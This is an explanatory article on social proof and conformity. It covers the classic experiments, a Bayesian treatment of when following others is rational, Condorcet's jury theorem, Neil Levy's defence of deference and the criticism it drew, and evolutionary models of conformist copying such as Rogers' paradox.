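# Social proof and conformity: when following other people is rational and when it misleads

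## What are social proof and conformity?

Social proof means treating other people's behaviour as evidence of the right thing to do. Conformity is a broader, looser term that covers most of the ways people bring their behaviour or opinions into line with a group's, whether or not they think the group is right. Psychologists have run experiments on both since the 1930s. Economists, biologists and philosophers study the same behaviour using their own models and definitions.

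A woman gets off a train in a foreign city at half past eight on a Monday morning. She wants the city centre, but she cannot read the signs and the station has two exits. Most of the passengers turn left, walking fast and not looking up, so she turns left too. She has learned something from the commuters, though they have told her nothing and do not know she is there. People who walk like that have made the trip before, and at that hour most of them are probably going to work, which in many cities means the centre.

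The psychologist Robert Cialdini gave this inference its popular name, social proof, in *Influence* (1984). He argues that people see a behaviour as more correct the more they see others doing it, whether they are deciding how fast to drive or how to eat the chicken at a dinner party. They rely on others most when the situation is unclear and they are unsure of themselves. Cialdini thinks the habit is mostly sound, because as a rule people make "fewer mistakes by acting in accord with social evidence than contrary to it", but he also thinks it is easy to exploit. Recorded laughter makes television audiences laugh longer and rate the jokes as funnier, even though they can tell it isn't a real audience, and bartenders put a few notes in their own tip jars at the start of the evening. Whether the rule holds is an empirical question, and the answer depends on who the others are and how they came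 to do what they are doing.

### Being right and being accepted

The woman in the station follows strangers whose opinion of her does not matter. Suppose instead that she is travelling with five new colleagues and is fairly sure the centre is to the right, but turns left with them to avoid a fuss. An onlooker would see the same behaviour in both cases.

Deutsch and Gerard named two kinds of social influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational influence leads a person "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence leads a person to meet other people's expectations to gain acceptance or avoid disapproval, whatever their private beliefs. Either can occur without the other. People say things they don't believe to please their friends, and they sometimes accept an opponent's belief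 as evidence without wanting to agree with him.

Social proof is an inference, and informational influence is its effect on the person who draws it. Informational influence is also broader, since it need not involve a crowd. Deutsch and Gerard point out that someone who misjudges two lines in an optical illusion will change their mind in much the same way after seeing what a trusted measuring instrument shows. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* gives an example similar to the station one, in which travellers follow a crowd to the baggage carousel. It adds that informational influence normally changes what people really think, whereas normative influence may change only what they do around others.

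In practice the two influences usually occur together, and separating them takes a specially designed experiment. Deutsch and Gerard adapted Solomon Asch's line-matching task, in which a subject hears several people give a plainly wrong answer, by varying who could see whom. Students who sat face to face with three confederates (people secretly working for the experimenters) made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction over two series of eighteen judgements. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button still averaged 5.92. People who judge such lines alone make hardly any errors, so Deutsch and Gerard concluded that the students were also treating the others' answers as evidence.

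That is plausible, but 5.92 is not a clean measure of it. Many of the students behind the partitions had not grasped that the others could not tell who was answering, so some of their errors may have been politeness. When students in the partitioned rooms first wrote down their own answer, the average fell to 1.37. Writing it down gave them no new evidence about the lines, so it would probably have made little difference if they had only been weighing evidence, unless it stopped them from misremembering what they had first seen. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, again with partitions in place, the average rose to 12.47, even though the prize rewarded accuracy. About half of these students mentioned, unprompted, a feeling of obligation to the group.

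### What other people's conduct can reveal

Private information is knowledge that a person gets from their own observation or reasoning and that others cannot see. For example, the woman may half remember a map that showed the centre to the right of the station. Social information is what a person learns from other people's actions, words or results, which in her case is the stream of commuters going left. When the two disagree, she has to decide how much weight each deserves.

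Philosophers also distinguish between first-order and higher-order evidence. First-order evidence, such as a sign, a map or a glimpse of the cathedral through the left-hand exit, bears directly on where the centre is. The movement of the crowd is higher-order evidence because it indicates what people who have seen the signs and maps concluded from them. Higher-order evidence can be strong without revealing the reasons behind it. The woman does not learn why left is the right way, so she cannot check whether the commuters' reason applies to her or whether, for example, they are heading for an office park. If she later finds a map she can read, the crowd should count for much less, because its value as evidence came from facts of the kind she can now see for herself.

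How much evidence a crowd provides also depends on whether people's judgements are independent, meaning that they don't derive from one another or from a shared source of error. Forty commuters who each know the way provide forty pieces of evidence, while forty tourists following one confident man provide only one. Forty strangers who all looked up the route in the same out-of-date app also provide only one, even though none of them is following anyone. From the platform, these crowds may look identical. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals* (Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen, 2019) gives the usual conditions for following a majority to work well, which are that each person is more likely to choose the right option than a wrong one and that they decide independently.

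### Copying, conforming and conformist transmission

Suppose 70% of the people in a town take the left exit, A, and 30% take the right exit, B. Researchers describe at least three ways a person might respond to seeing this, and they call two of them conformity.

A newcomer with no view of her own might pick someone at random and copy them, which gives her a 70% chance of doing A. This is unbiased copying, in which the probability of adopting a behaviour equals its share of the population. She will probably end up with the majority, but she gives it no extra weight. If every newcomer does the same, the town stays at roughly 70 to 30.

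In conformist transmission, people join the majority at a rate higher than its share of the group. In Morgan and colleagues' example, if the majority is 70% of the group, a naive learner must have a greater than 70% chance of joining it. In a standard model with a moderately strong bias, the chance is about 84%. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (2024), a review of research on how migrants and host societies change one another, explains why researchers in cultural evolution insist on this higher rate. Unbiased copying leaves the mix of behaviours unchanged, but even a weak conformist bias, repeated over many rounds, moves the more common behaviour towards 100%, and so can keep neighbouring groups different from one another.

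Psychologists usually use "conformity" to mean something else, which requires a person to already have information or an opinion to give up. Germar, Sultan and colleagues (2018), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) stick to what they have learned*, describe conformity in this sense as forgoing personal information in order to go along with the majority. Capuano and Chekroun (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, define it as adjusting one's behaviour, opinions or attitudes to the majority's, even when one holds a dissenting view. For example, a man who has always used B and believes it is quicker conforms if he sees the crowd and switches to A. This kind of conformity doesn't depend on the 70% threshold. If twenty out of a hundred such men switch, and none would have switched without seeing the crowd, a psychologist has found conformity. Their behaviour doesn't test conformist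 transmission, because none of the men was naive.

The dog experiment tested conformity in the psychologist's sense. Germar and colleagues trained 117 dogs to go round a nine-metre wall on one particular side. Each dog then watched either no other dogs, one dog or three dogs go round the opposite side. The single dog made the trip three times and the three dogs once each, so that only the number of individuals differed. If dogs had followed three dogs more often than one, that would have counted as conformity. The researchers found no significant difference between the conditions, and the dogs mostly kept to the side they had learned. The result does not show how an untrained dog would choose, which is what a test of conformist transmission would need to measure.

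The phrase "70% of the group" is ambiguous, because an observer may count people or actions. Morgan and colleagues work out when the two counts disagree. If the 30% who use the right-hand exit pass through it three times as often as the others use theirs, 56% of the trips a bystander sees will be through that exit. A bystander who counts trips will mistake the minority for the majority. Frequent or conspicuous behaviour can look more popular than it is, even when nobody intends to deceive.

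### Judging a shortcut by its surroundings

A heuristic, such as "go where the commuters go", is a simple rule that ignores most of the available information but still gives a usable answer much of the time. Cialdini calls social proof a convenient shortcut. *The Science of Persuasion*, a page from his company Influence at Work, argues that people need such shortcuts because modern life is too overloaded for them to consider everything before every decision. That is a fair reason to use shortcuts, but it doesn't help distinguish good ones from bad ones.

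Every heuristic sometimes fails, as does nearly everything else people do, so an occasional failure doesn't show that the rule is a bad one. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have argued that a heuristic is good to the extent that it fits the environment in which people use it, a standard they call ecological rationality. Applying this standard means comparing the heuristic with the other things a person could do in that environment, taking into account the time and effort they would require.

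Some invented numbers illustrate the standard. Suppose the wrong exit adds a twenty-minute detour to the woman's journey, and the information desk is always right but has a ten-minute queue. If the Monday crowd is heading for the centre nine times out of ten, following it delays her by two minutes on average, and she would be foolish to queue. On the day of a cup final, most of the passengers are going to the stadium, and the crowd leads to the centre perhaps three times in ten. Following it then delays her by fourteen minutes on average, so the queue is the better choice. Her rule is the same on both days, so she needs some way of telling which kind of day it is, and she may not have one.

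### Two early demonstrations

In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), Muzafer Sherif had people make judgments with almost no information. A stationary point of light in a dark room seems to wander, an illusion called the autokinetic effect. The encyclopedia entry *Autokinetic Effect* attributes it partly to tiny eye movements, which the visual system cannot compensate for without a frame of reference. Sherif asked people to estimate how far the light had moved, a hundred times per session. When tested alone, each person settled on their own range. The median estimates of nineteen subjects ran from about a third of an inch to more than nine and a half inches.

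He then formed eight pairs and eight trios, whose members called out their estimates aloud to each other. In half of these groups, members first judged alone, and their estimates converged once they judged together. In one pair, the two medians were 6.81 inches apart when they judged alone, 1.50 inches apart in their first joint session and 0.34 inches apart in their third. The other groups judged together from the start and converged at once. When their members later judged alone, the medians within each group differed by less than an inch. Only about a quarter of the subjects who answered the question thought the others had influenced them.

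People who keep to a group's standard when nobody is listening are probably not just being polite, so the result looks more like informational than normative influence. But it does not show that they were still deferring to the group, because people tended to keep whatever standard they started with. Four people whom Sherif tested alone on three different days kept to their own first standard in much the same way. Agreement also did not bring anyone closer to the truth. The light never moved, and because everyone was subject to the same illusion, their estimates were not independent even before anyone had spoken.

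In *Note on the Drawing Power of Crowds of Different Size* (1969), Stanley Milgram, Leonard Bickman and Lawrence Berkowitz had confederates stop on a busy New York pavement and stare up at a sixth-floor window for a minute. When one person stared, 42% of passers-by looked up and 4% stopped. When fifteen did, 86% looked up and 40% stopped. The passers-by were among strangers, so probably few looked up in order to be liked. Far more of them looked up than stopped, which would have taken more time. Fifteen people staring at a window would ordinarily be better evidence of something worth seeing than one, but these fifteen were all following the same instruction. Many passers-by may also have inferred nothing, because people follow one another's gaze almost by reflex.

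The claim that following others is a rational shortcut assumes that the person knows little about the matter, that other people's conduct carries information about it, and that using this information takes less effort than finding out directly. The woman in the station meets all three conditions on an ordinary Monday. Sherif's subjects also knew little, but their companions' estimates carried no information about the light, which was standing still. Finding out also took little effort. One subject held a finger between his eye and the light, noticed that the light never crossed it, and asked whether it was really moving.

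## Why can it be rational to do what others are doing?

Basic probability theory is enough to work out how strong another person's choice is as evidence. Suppose the woman has found her way out of the station and wants to visit the castle. Two trams, A and B, leave from the square outside, but only one goes there. She half understands the route map and leans towards A, but she is right about this kind of puzzle only 60% of the time. Then three other visitors with castle guidebooks, who are exactly as good with maps as she is, study the map. Each chooses without seeing what the others do, and all three board tram B.

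Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. Before anyone looks at the map, the odds between the trams are even, or 1 to 1. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds on B by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if B is the castle tram divided by its probability if A is. A visitor who is right 60% of the time chooses B with probability 0.6 if B is correct and 0.4 if A is, so each visitor multiplies the odds by 1.5. The woman's own reading favours A just as strongly, so it divides them by 1.5:

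odds on B = (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) / 1.5 = 1.5² = 2.25

Odds of 2.25 to 1 are a probability of about 69%. She should take tram B, even though none of the three is a better judge than she is, because her reading is one of four and deserves no more weight than the others.

If the second and third visitors just followed the first, they would have boarded B whichever tram went to the castle. Their choices then have a likelihood ratio of 1 and give the woman no evidence. The first visitor's reading and her own cancel out, so the odds fall back to even. Even occasional copying greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose the second and third visitors each had a 50% chance of following the person ahead without looking at the map. Each would then board B with probability 0.8 if B were correct and 0.7 if A were, a ratio of only 8/7, and the woman's final probability for B would be about 57%.

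The calculation requires independence only in the sense that, given which tram really goes to the castle, one visitor's mistake does not make another's more likely. The visitors' choices will still tend to agree, because they are all reading the same map and are more often right than wrong.

The answer also depends on how accurately she reads the map and what else she knows. If she were right 80% of the time, her own reading would be worth a factor of 4, which outweighs the visitors' combined 3.375, so she should stay with A. The threshold is about 77% accuracy. She should also stay with A if a castle painted on its side made her think, before any map readings, that A was nine times as likely as B. The readings would then only lower the odds on A from 9:1 to 4:1.

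When everyone is equally accurate, each choice of A cancels one choice of B, so only the margin matters. A split of thirteen to eleven is then exactly as strong evidence for A as a split of three to one. This holds if an observer knows how accurate people are. Usually she doesn't, and a near-even split among two dozen people is a sign that most of them are guessing.

### How a majority can do better than its members

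The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a related result in 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes as the first and simplest of a family of jury theorems. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If the members judge independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (with odd numbers to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

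If each member of a group is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven and 98% in a group of 101. Individual errors mostly cancel, while the members' slight tendency towards the truth adds up. If each member is right only 40% of the time, larger groups do worse. The majority is right about 25% of the time in a group of eleven and 2% in a group of 101.

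These figures are averages over all the ways a vote might go. Someone who knows the actual count can judge more accurately how likely the majority is to be right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a vote of eleven to none makes the odds about 86 to 1 that the majority is right, whereas a vote of six to five is no stronger evidence than one person's opinion.

Real crowds do not approach certainty as they grow. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) object that voters are notoriously not independent. They prove a version of the jury theorem, from premises they think defensible, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, they argue that the theorem's two main conditions, competence and independence, are in tension.

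For example, suppose four out of five questions are ordinary, and people get those right 70% of the time. The fifth is misleading, and people get it right only 20% of the time. Their average accuracy is 60%. A majority of eleven people is right about 74% of the time and a majority of 101 about 80%, but larger crowds do no better, because most people get the misleading questions wrong. Across all the questions, people do better than chance, but their answers aren't independent, because one person's mistake suggests that the question is misleading and that others will get it wrong too. On the misleading questions alone, their answers are independent, but people do worse than chance.

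### What other people's calm is worth

People also learn from what others do not do. A passenger on a plane hears a thud and looks at the flight attendant, who goes on pouring coffee. The attendant's calm is evidence that the plane is safe, because in danger the attendant would probably have reacted, such as by calling the cockpit or hurriedly packing away the trolley. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the attendant would be to notice danger and visibly react to it.

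Suppose a passenger hears a thud on a plane and thinks there is a 10% chance that it means trouble. If it does, the flight attendant has a 90% chance of noticing and then an 80% chance of showing alarm, so she would appear calm in 28% of dangerous cases. If she always appears calm in harmless ones, her calm should lower the passenger's estimate from 10% to about 3%. If the airline had trained her to hide alarm so well that she would show it only 20% of the time, her calm would lower the estimate only to about 8%. The calm of a man asleep in the next seat would barely lower it, because he probably wouldn't have noticed any trouble.

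If twenty drowsy passengers all keep still, that could be good evidence that nothing is wrong, provided each would react to danger independently. It is much weaker evidence if each is keeping still while checking whether anyone else is worried. Students may have done this in an experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a waiting room.

In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), the philosopher Neil Levy applies this idea to climate change, arguing that if the people someone identifies with aren't worried about it, that person has a genuine reason not to worry either. He is right that this is evidence, but by the same arithmetic it is probably very weak. An ordinary neighbour has little chance of noticing a slow change in global averages unaided, and one who was deeply worried would probably still drive to work, so neighbours would behave much the same whether or not climate change was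 a serious threat.

### The price of finding out

The woman in the square could also ask a tram inspector, who is sure to know. As with the queue at the information desk, asking makes sense only if it takes less time than she would otherwise expect to lose, and that expected loss shrinks as more people agree. If the wrong tram would delay her by thirty minutes, she would lose about nine minutes on average by following the three visitors. If ten independent visitors had boarded B and none had boarded A, she would lose less than a minute on average, so she shouldn't bother asking.

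The stakes matter just as much. If the wrong tram meant missing a flight, a 31% chance of error would be far too high, and she should find the inspector even if it took 15 minutes.

Following others is sensible for her, but it may not help the next person. If she boards tram B without relying on her own reading, a newcomer would be wrong to count her choice as a fourth independent judgement. A run of such choices can become an information cascade, in which each person does best to follow their predecessors, regardless of their own private information.

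### Levy's case for deference

Gigerenzer judges a shortcut by how well it works in its surroundings, a standard he calls ecological rationality. Levy thinks copying deserves a stronger defence. He points out that, by this standard alone, throwing dice would be a rational way to choose investments if a benevolent God made sure the dice came up right. Copying is different because what other people do is evidence about the answer. Someone who gives that evidence the right weight is therefore reasoning well in the ordinary sense, which Levy calls being directly rational.

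Levy uses this to explain what he calls bad beliefs, which conflict with those of the relevant authorities even though the evidence against them, or the fact that the authorities reject them, is widely available. His main example is climate change denial. Levy thinks that most people who hold such beliefs have reasoned properly from misleading evidence, whereas the usual explanation is that they are lazy or biased. He compares them to a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have altered the map from the tourist office.

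The evidence he has in mind is mostly higher-order. He borrows a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which five friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally. One works out in his head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. Their disagreement is evidence that at least one of them has made a mistake, even though it doesn't show where the mistake is, so both should become less confident. Someone alone against seven others should become much less confident, particularly if the sum is hard and the others worked it out separately.

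More controversially, Levy extends the argument to unstated recommendations. He thinks an employer who makes a certain pension contribution the default is implicitly recommending it. If a contract put 98% of a $60,000 salary into a retirement fund by default, the employee would wonder whether whoever wrote it was competent, which suggests that people normally expect a default to be a reasonable choice. Levy also cites experiments in which people took defaults to reflect expert opinion.

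Aberegg, Haponik and Terry (2005) described a patient to lung specialists, and 54% said they would order a CT scan. When other specialists were told that a colleague had already ordered the scan but it hadn't been done yet, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers called this a bias, since the colleague's order doesn't change the patient's symptoms. Levy replies that the order is evidence of what another doctor concluded, which should count for a good deal when specialists are almost evenly divided. The difference could therefore be rational, but some of the specialists may simply have disliked overruling a colleague, which would be normative influence.

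The hardest case for Levy is ballot order, where candidates near the top gain some votes from their position. The philosopher John Doris has cited this as an example of a "deeply unintelligent" influence, since the order is usually set by a lottery or something equally irrelevant. Levy answers that people generally put the most important things first, as news bulletins do, so a voter who knows nothing else may reasonably take the order as a hint. He adds that the order sways only voters who know little about the candidates or have no real preference between them, as weak evidence should.

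But a voter who knows the order was drawn by lottery should give it no weight, because the best candidate is no more likely than any other to come first. Indifferent voters who tick the first name to get it over with would also give that candidate extra votes, without inferring anything from the order. Levy says he knows of no direct evidence that voters take the order as a recommendation.

A better test would be to tell people that an arrangement was random and see whether it still influenced them. Stephen Gadsby proposed a similar test for defaults in a *Philosophical Psychology* symposium on Levy's book. In *Response to Commentators* (2023), Levy predicts that people will be discerning, and he is confident that knowing this would at least weaken the effect.

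Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, extends the idea further, to the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Levy suggests that the wording implicitly recommends the wrong answer, and that some people who seem careless are deferring to that recommendation. This stretches the idea a long way, because if a tempting wrong answer counts as testimony, it is hard to say what would count as an ordinary careless mistake.

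### Locke, Kant and thinking for oneself

All this goes against a long tradition in philosophy. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke wrote that "we may as rationally hope to see with other Men's Eyes" as to know things through other people's understanding. In his 1784 essay on the Enlightenment, Immanuel Kant described immaturity as the inability to use one's understanding without the guidance of others, and blamed it on a lack of courage more than a lack of intelligence.

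Locke's view conflicts less with the Bayesian argument than it seems to, because he was writing about knowledge. He thought that borrowing an opinion, even a true one, did not give a person knowledge of the matter. He could therefore accept that the woman on tram B was sensible to follow the others and still deny that she had learned the route. She has a 69% chance of reaching the castle but doesn't know why B would be the right tram. If the driver announces a diversion, she will be lost again, while someone who had understood the map might not be.

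Levy replies to Kant that one of the main uses of a person's own understanding is to find good guidance, so thinking for oneself and deferring to others need not conflict. He allows that Kant may have been right about the people of his time, who perhaps had too little opportunity or motivation to think for themselves, but he leaves that question to historians. He also accepts that deference alone isn't enough. Other people's opinions are reliable largely because some of them have examined the matter directly. If everyone in the square had waited for someone else to read the map, there would have been nothing to copy.

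He admits that his own book puts him in an awkward position. It is one man's argument against the prevailing view, and in it he concludes that people should usually be wary of such arguments outside their own expertise. He says this tension "remains unresolved".

### Levy's critics

Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in *The (higher-order) evidential significance of attention and trust*, observes that Levy does not use "higher-order evidence" in the usual way. The term usually means evidence that one may have mishandled the evidence one already has, such as the friend's answer in the restaurant case. But a visitor who hears that a restaurant is good may have no evidence of her own to mishandle. Levy accepts that his usage needs defending, and replies that the recommendation is still evidence about someone else's evidence. The argument for copying others depends little on what this evidence is called.

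Her more important worry is that people who recommend the same thing may not be independent, and that someone may have manipulated what they see. Levy thinks critics exaggerate the lack of independence. He argues that hardly anyone passes on a claim with no regard for whether it is true. People consider whether the claim is plausible and whether its source is competent and well-meaning, so each person who repeats it adds some evidence for it.

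The visitors who sometimes copied one another each added a factor of 8/7, far less than the 1.5 they would have added by always reading the map themselves. Judging a claim by its plausibility also works poorly when everyone relies on the same background beliefs, because they will all accept the same falsehoods.

Dan Williams, another contributor to the symposium, objects that most people's opinions on a question such as climate change are neither independent nor well informed, so their agreement shouldn't count for much. In Levy's account of the exchange, a conservative who rejects climate science isn't relying only on her friends. She and her friends also listen to politicians and news outlets that, as far as she can tell, consult real experts. That may make her trust understandable, but it also makes her friends' agreement weaker evidence. If a hundred of them rely on the same few broadcasters,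 their agreement adds little to the broadcasters' word.

Psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe a statement they have met before. Gadsby takes this effect as a sign of processes that are not rational at all. Levy replies that familiarity is a rough guide to how many sources have made a claim, and that a claim with more sources is more likely to be true. This works when the repetitions come from different people who have looked into the matter, but not when someone sees the same advertisement ten times, because that is only one source.

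Williams also questions what Levy's view implies about societies with terrible beliefs. If the recognised authorities in a society teach white supremacy and most people accept it, the view seems to imply that an ordinary member is rational to accept it too. It also seems to imply that Mary Wollstonecraft was irrational to reject the eighteenth-century elite consensus that women were intellectually inferior.

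Levy accepts most of this. He writes that extreme ideologies are often rational from the believer's point of view, partly because oppression produces evidence that appears to justify it. For example, people crammed into slums look dirty and grasping to outsiders. He denies that Wollstonecraft was irrational. He thinks her position was unusual, so orthodox opinion rationally carried less weight for her than for most women. He also accepts a point from Kathleen Murphy-Hollies and Chiara Caporuscio, that on his view whether the people one trusts are reliable is largely a matter of luck. These answers are consistent, since misleading evidence can mislead a careful thinker, but they make calling a belief "rational" much weaker praise than it sounds.

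In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, Simpson and Handfield (2025) want, like Levy, to improve the information people encounter, but they think he makes it far too easy to count as rational. Levy had used the example of nineteenth-century explorers who ignored life-saving advice about diet from indigenous people to show the harm of refusing to defer. Simpson and Handfield point out that the explorers deferred constantly, on navigation for instance, but not to outsiders. Creationists who trust only other creationists seem to be making the same mistake, since they know that many people outside their group disagree.

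Simpson and Handfield imagine a follower of a doomsday cult. The leader is clever and charismatic, and his believers include teachers and lawyers. When the date he announced for the end of the world passes, he explains why it will really happen a year later. An outsider tells the follower that she has joined a cult. The follower can't check the leader's astronomy, and he still has all his marks of authority, but she can see that his story doesn't make sense. Simpson and Handfield think she should stop deferring to him, and that a view on which people defer to authorities because they are authorities can't explain why.

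In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, Levy (2025) replies that his critics have misread him, though he partly blames his own presentation. He argues that deference is rational because testimony is evidence and people update on it roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, not because deference helps groups to succeed. He doesn't defend uncritical deference. He thinks people already assess a speaker's competence and motives, and the plausibility of what they hear, using abilities that normally develop as they grow up.

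Simpson and Handfield had some grounds for their reading. They quote a passage from *Bad Beliefs* that recommends "relatively unquestioning deference to authoritative sources because they're authoritative", which is hard to reconcile with deference that is already critical.

Levy agrees that the cult follower should be alert to signs that her leader is unreliable. But he rejects any general rule of heavily discounting a source that seems to be explaining away its failures. Climate sceptics make that charge against scientists, accusing them of switching from "global warming" to "climate change" because of cold winters. Someone who thinks they have caught the experts out should usually suspect their own reasoning first and consult other people with expertise before deciding. Levy also suggests that many people who claim to believe conspiracy theories with almost no evidence, such as QAnon,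 do not believe them. They may be trolling, showing support for their side or enjoying themselves.

That is probably true of some of them. It also makes his theory harder to test, because a belief that seems irrational may rest on hidden social evidence, or may not be a belief at all. Probability theory implies that other people's opinions are evidence, but we need psychology experiments to find out whether people give those opinions roughly the right weight.

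Suppose a cult member starts out 90% sure that her leader is a true prophet. She thinks a true prophet's dated predictions come true 95% of the time, and a false prophet's 1% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, she should be about 31% sure of him after the first failed prediction and about 2% sure after the second. If she still confidently awaits a third date, either she never expected a true prophet to be reliable about dates or she is not updating as the theorem requires.

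## When does evolution favour copying the majority?

A habit of copying the majority can spread without anyone calculating its value, provided that individuals who have it survive and reproduce better, on average, than those who don't. The woman in the square could calculate what three strangers' choices were worth because she knew how accurate they were and that none of them had copied, but few people and no birds have that information. To study when the habit would spread, researchers model populations whose members learn from one another over many generations. This problem is harder than the woman's because the value of copying depends on how many others are copying too.

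### How a small majority takes over

*Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* gives a standard formula for conformist transmission. If there are two behaviours, A and B, the probability that a learner adopts A is

P(A) = x^f / (x^f + (1 − x)^f)

where x is the proportion of the population that does A, and f is the strength of the bias towards the majority. When f = 1, P(A) equals x, which is unbiased copying. When f is above 1, the more common behaviour attracts more than its share of learners, and when f is below 1 it attracts less.

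The formula raises the odds on A to the power f. If 60% of people do A, the odds are 1.5 to 1. With f = 2 they become 2.25 to 1, so 69% of the next round of learners adopt A. If all later learners follow the same rule, the figure rises to 84%, then 96%, then 99.8%. With f = 1 it stays at 60%, apart from chance fluctuations in small populations. Even f = 1.1, a bias too small to notice in an individual, takes A from 60% to over 99% in 26 rounds.

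The outcome doesn't depend on whether A is a good idea. If A had started at 40%, the same bias would have eliminated it. Inventions are at the greatest disadvantage because they all start out rare. When 1% of people do something new, a learner with f = 2 has about a one in ten thousand chance of adopting it, compared with one in a hundred under unbiased copying.

### Different places and changing times

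Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) how evolution could still favour conformity. Their model has two habitats, each suited to a different behaviour. In each habitat, learning makes the behaviour that suits it more common, while migrants keep bringing in the other one.

Copying the majority works better than copying one person at random when the better behaviour is already the more common one. Suppose that 75% of the farmers in a dry valley grow millet, which suits the climate, and the rest grow rice, as many of them did in the wetter places they came from. A young farmer who copies one neighbour at random has a 75% chance of growing millet. If she looks at three neighbours and does what most of them do, her chance rises to 84%, for the same reason that Condorcet's juries do better than their individual members. But if only 40% of the farmers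 grew millet, following the majority of three would give her a 35% chance, and she would do better to copy one neighbour at random.

The anthropologist John Tooby objected that environments also change over time. Just after a change, the behaviour that now works best is rare. He argued that a bias towards the majority strong enough to keep neighbouring groups different would also stop that behaviour from spreading.

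Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, answered him with simulations in which the environment varied from place to place and over time. Each simulated person inherited how much they relied on copying and how strongly they favoured the majority when they copied. People acted on their own evidence if it was clear enough and otherwise copied. Those who ended up with the wrong behaviour were less likely to survive, so dispositions that led to the right behaviour spread. Almost everyone started out relying only on individual learning. Henrich and Boyd ran 152 simulations of 300,000 generations each, varying how often the environment changed, how accurate individual learning was, how many people migrated and how many separate populations there were.

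Strong conformity evolved under most of these conditions. In one series, people who relied only on their own evidence were right 84% of the time, and 2% of people moved in each generation. When the environment switched in 2% of generations, people evolved to copy about two-thirds of the time and nearly always went with the majority. When it switched in 30% of generations, they copied only a fifth of the time but still strongly favoured the majority. The bias collapsed only when the environment switched in more than about 40% of generations, a rate at which the previous generation's behaviour gives almost no information about what works now.

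People also copied more when it was hard to learn alone. When individual learning was less than about 79% accurate, some 85% of learning was social, but when it was 94.5% accurate, only 15% was. Henrich and Boyd give an example of each extreme. Hardly anyone could learn from their own experience that sunbathing causes skin cancer decades later, but a driver who touches the radiator cap of an overheated engine once learns not to do it again. Conformity evolved less strongly without migration, because nearly everyone in a place was already doing the right thing, so copying a random neighbour worked about as well as copying the majority.

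A made-up example shows why change does less damage than Tooby feared. Suppose a third of each generation learn for themselves and are right 90% of the time, while the rest follow the majority among three people from the previous generation. A sudden change then leaves only 5% of people doing the right thing.

| Generations after the change | Copiers follow a majority of three | Copiers follow one person at random |
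|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% right | 33% right |
| 2 | 45% | 52% |
| 3 | 58% | 65% |
| 4 | 71% | 73% |
| 5 | 83% | 79% |
| 6 | 92% | 83% |
| Long run | 96% | 90% |

The conformists fall behind for four generations and are ahead from then on, so they gain overall if changes are far enough apart. This works only because the individual learners push the new behaviour past 50%. If only a tenth of each generation learned for themselves, the share of people doing the right thing would get stuck at about 13% among conformists, but would still rise slowly to 90% among random copiers. Tooby was right about a population in which nearly everybody copies. In the simulations, frequent change tended to keep populations from reaching that point, because it made people copy less.

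Henrich and Boyd also wanted to explain why neighbouring peoples stay different. Suppose two groups disagree about the proper bride price, and in each generation 5% of each group take their view from the other. Under unbiased copying, the gap between them shrinks by 10% per generation and halves in about seven. (Henrich and Boyd say it shrinks by 5%, but that would be true only if one group's views did not change.) Yet when the Nuer of southern Sudan conquered and settled Dinka land in the nineteenth century, they kept their own ways for more than a hundred years. Conformity could account for this, but so could punishing people who break the rules. Practices may also persist because they work only in combination with others. European shipbuilders did not adopt Chinese hulls, for example, because all their skills and suppliers were suited to their own design. Henrich and Boyd accept that all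 three explanations may apply, so lasting differences between groups are only weak evidence of conformist copying.

### Rogers' paradox

A habit can spread by natural selection without making the population any better off. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) showed that this might be true of copying, using an imaginary animal called the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves which of two behaviours suits the current environment. This always works, but it takes time or exposes them to danger. Others copy a random member of the previous generation.

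Suppose every snerdwump starts with a fitness of 1. The right behaviour adds 1 and the wrong one subtracts 1. Finding out which behaviour is right subtracts 0.5, so individual learners always end up with 1.5. Each generation has a 20% chance of an upheaval, after which the two behaviours are equally likely to be right.

The first copier does very well. It copies an individual learner who was right a generation ago, and 80% of the time nothing has changed since. After an upheaval it is as likely to gain 1 as to lose 1, which averages out to nothing. Its average fitness is therefore 1.8, and copiers start to multiply. As they do, more of them copy other copiers, whose information is older. If p is the proportion of copiers, their average fitness in Rogers' model is

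1 + 0.8(1 − p) / (1 − 0.8p)

The fitness of copiers falls to about 1.67 when half the population copies and to 1.5 when three-quarters do. Copiers then stop spreading, because they no longer do better than individual learners. Everyone now has a fitness of 1.5, the same as before there were any copiers. If everyone copied, nobody would check the environment, and average fitness would be 1, no better than guessing.

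Slower change doesn't raise average fitness. If upheavals came in only 5% of generations, copiers would spread to about 95% of the population, and average fitness would still be 1.5. *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009) compares copiers to animals that scrounge food others have found. Scroungers save themselves the effort of searching as long as there are enough producers, the animals that find the food, and they multiply until the advantage is gone.

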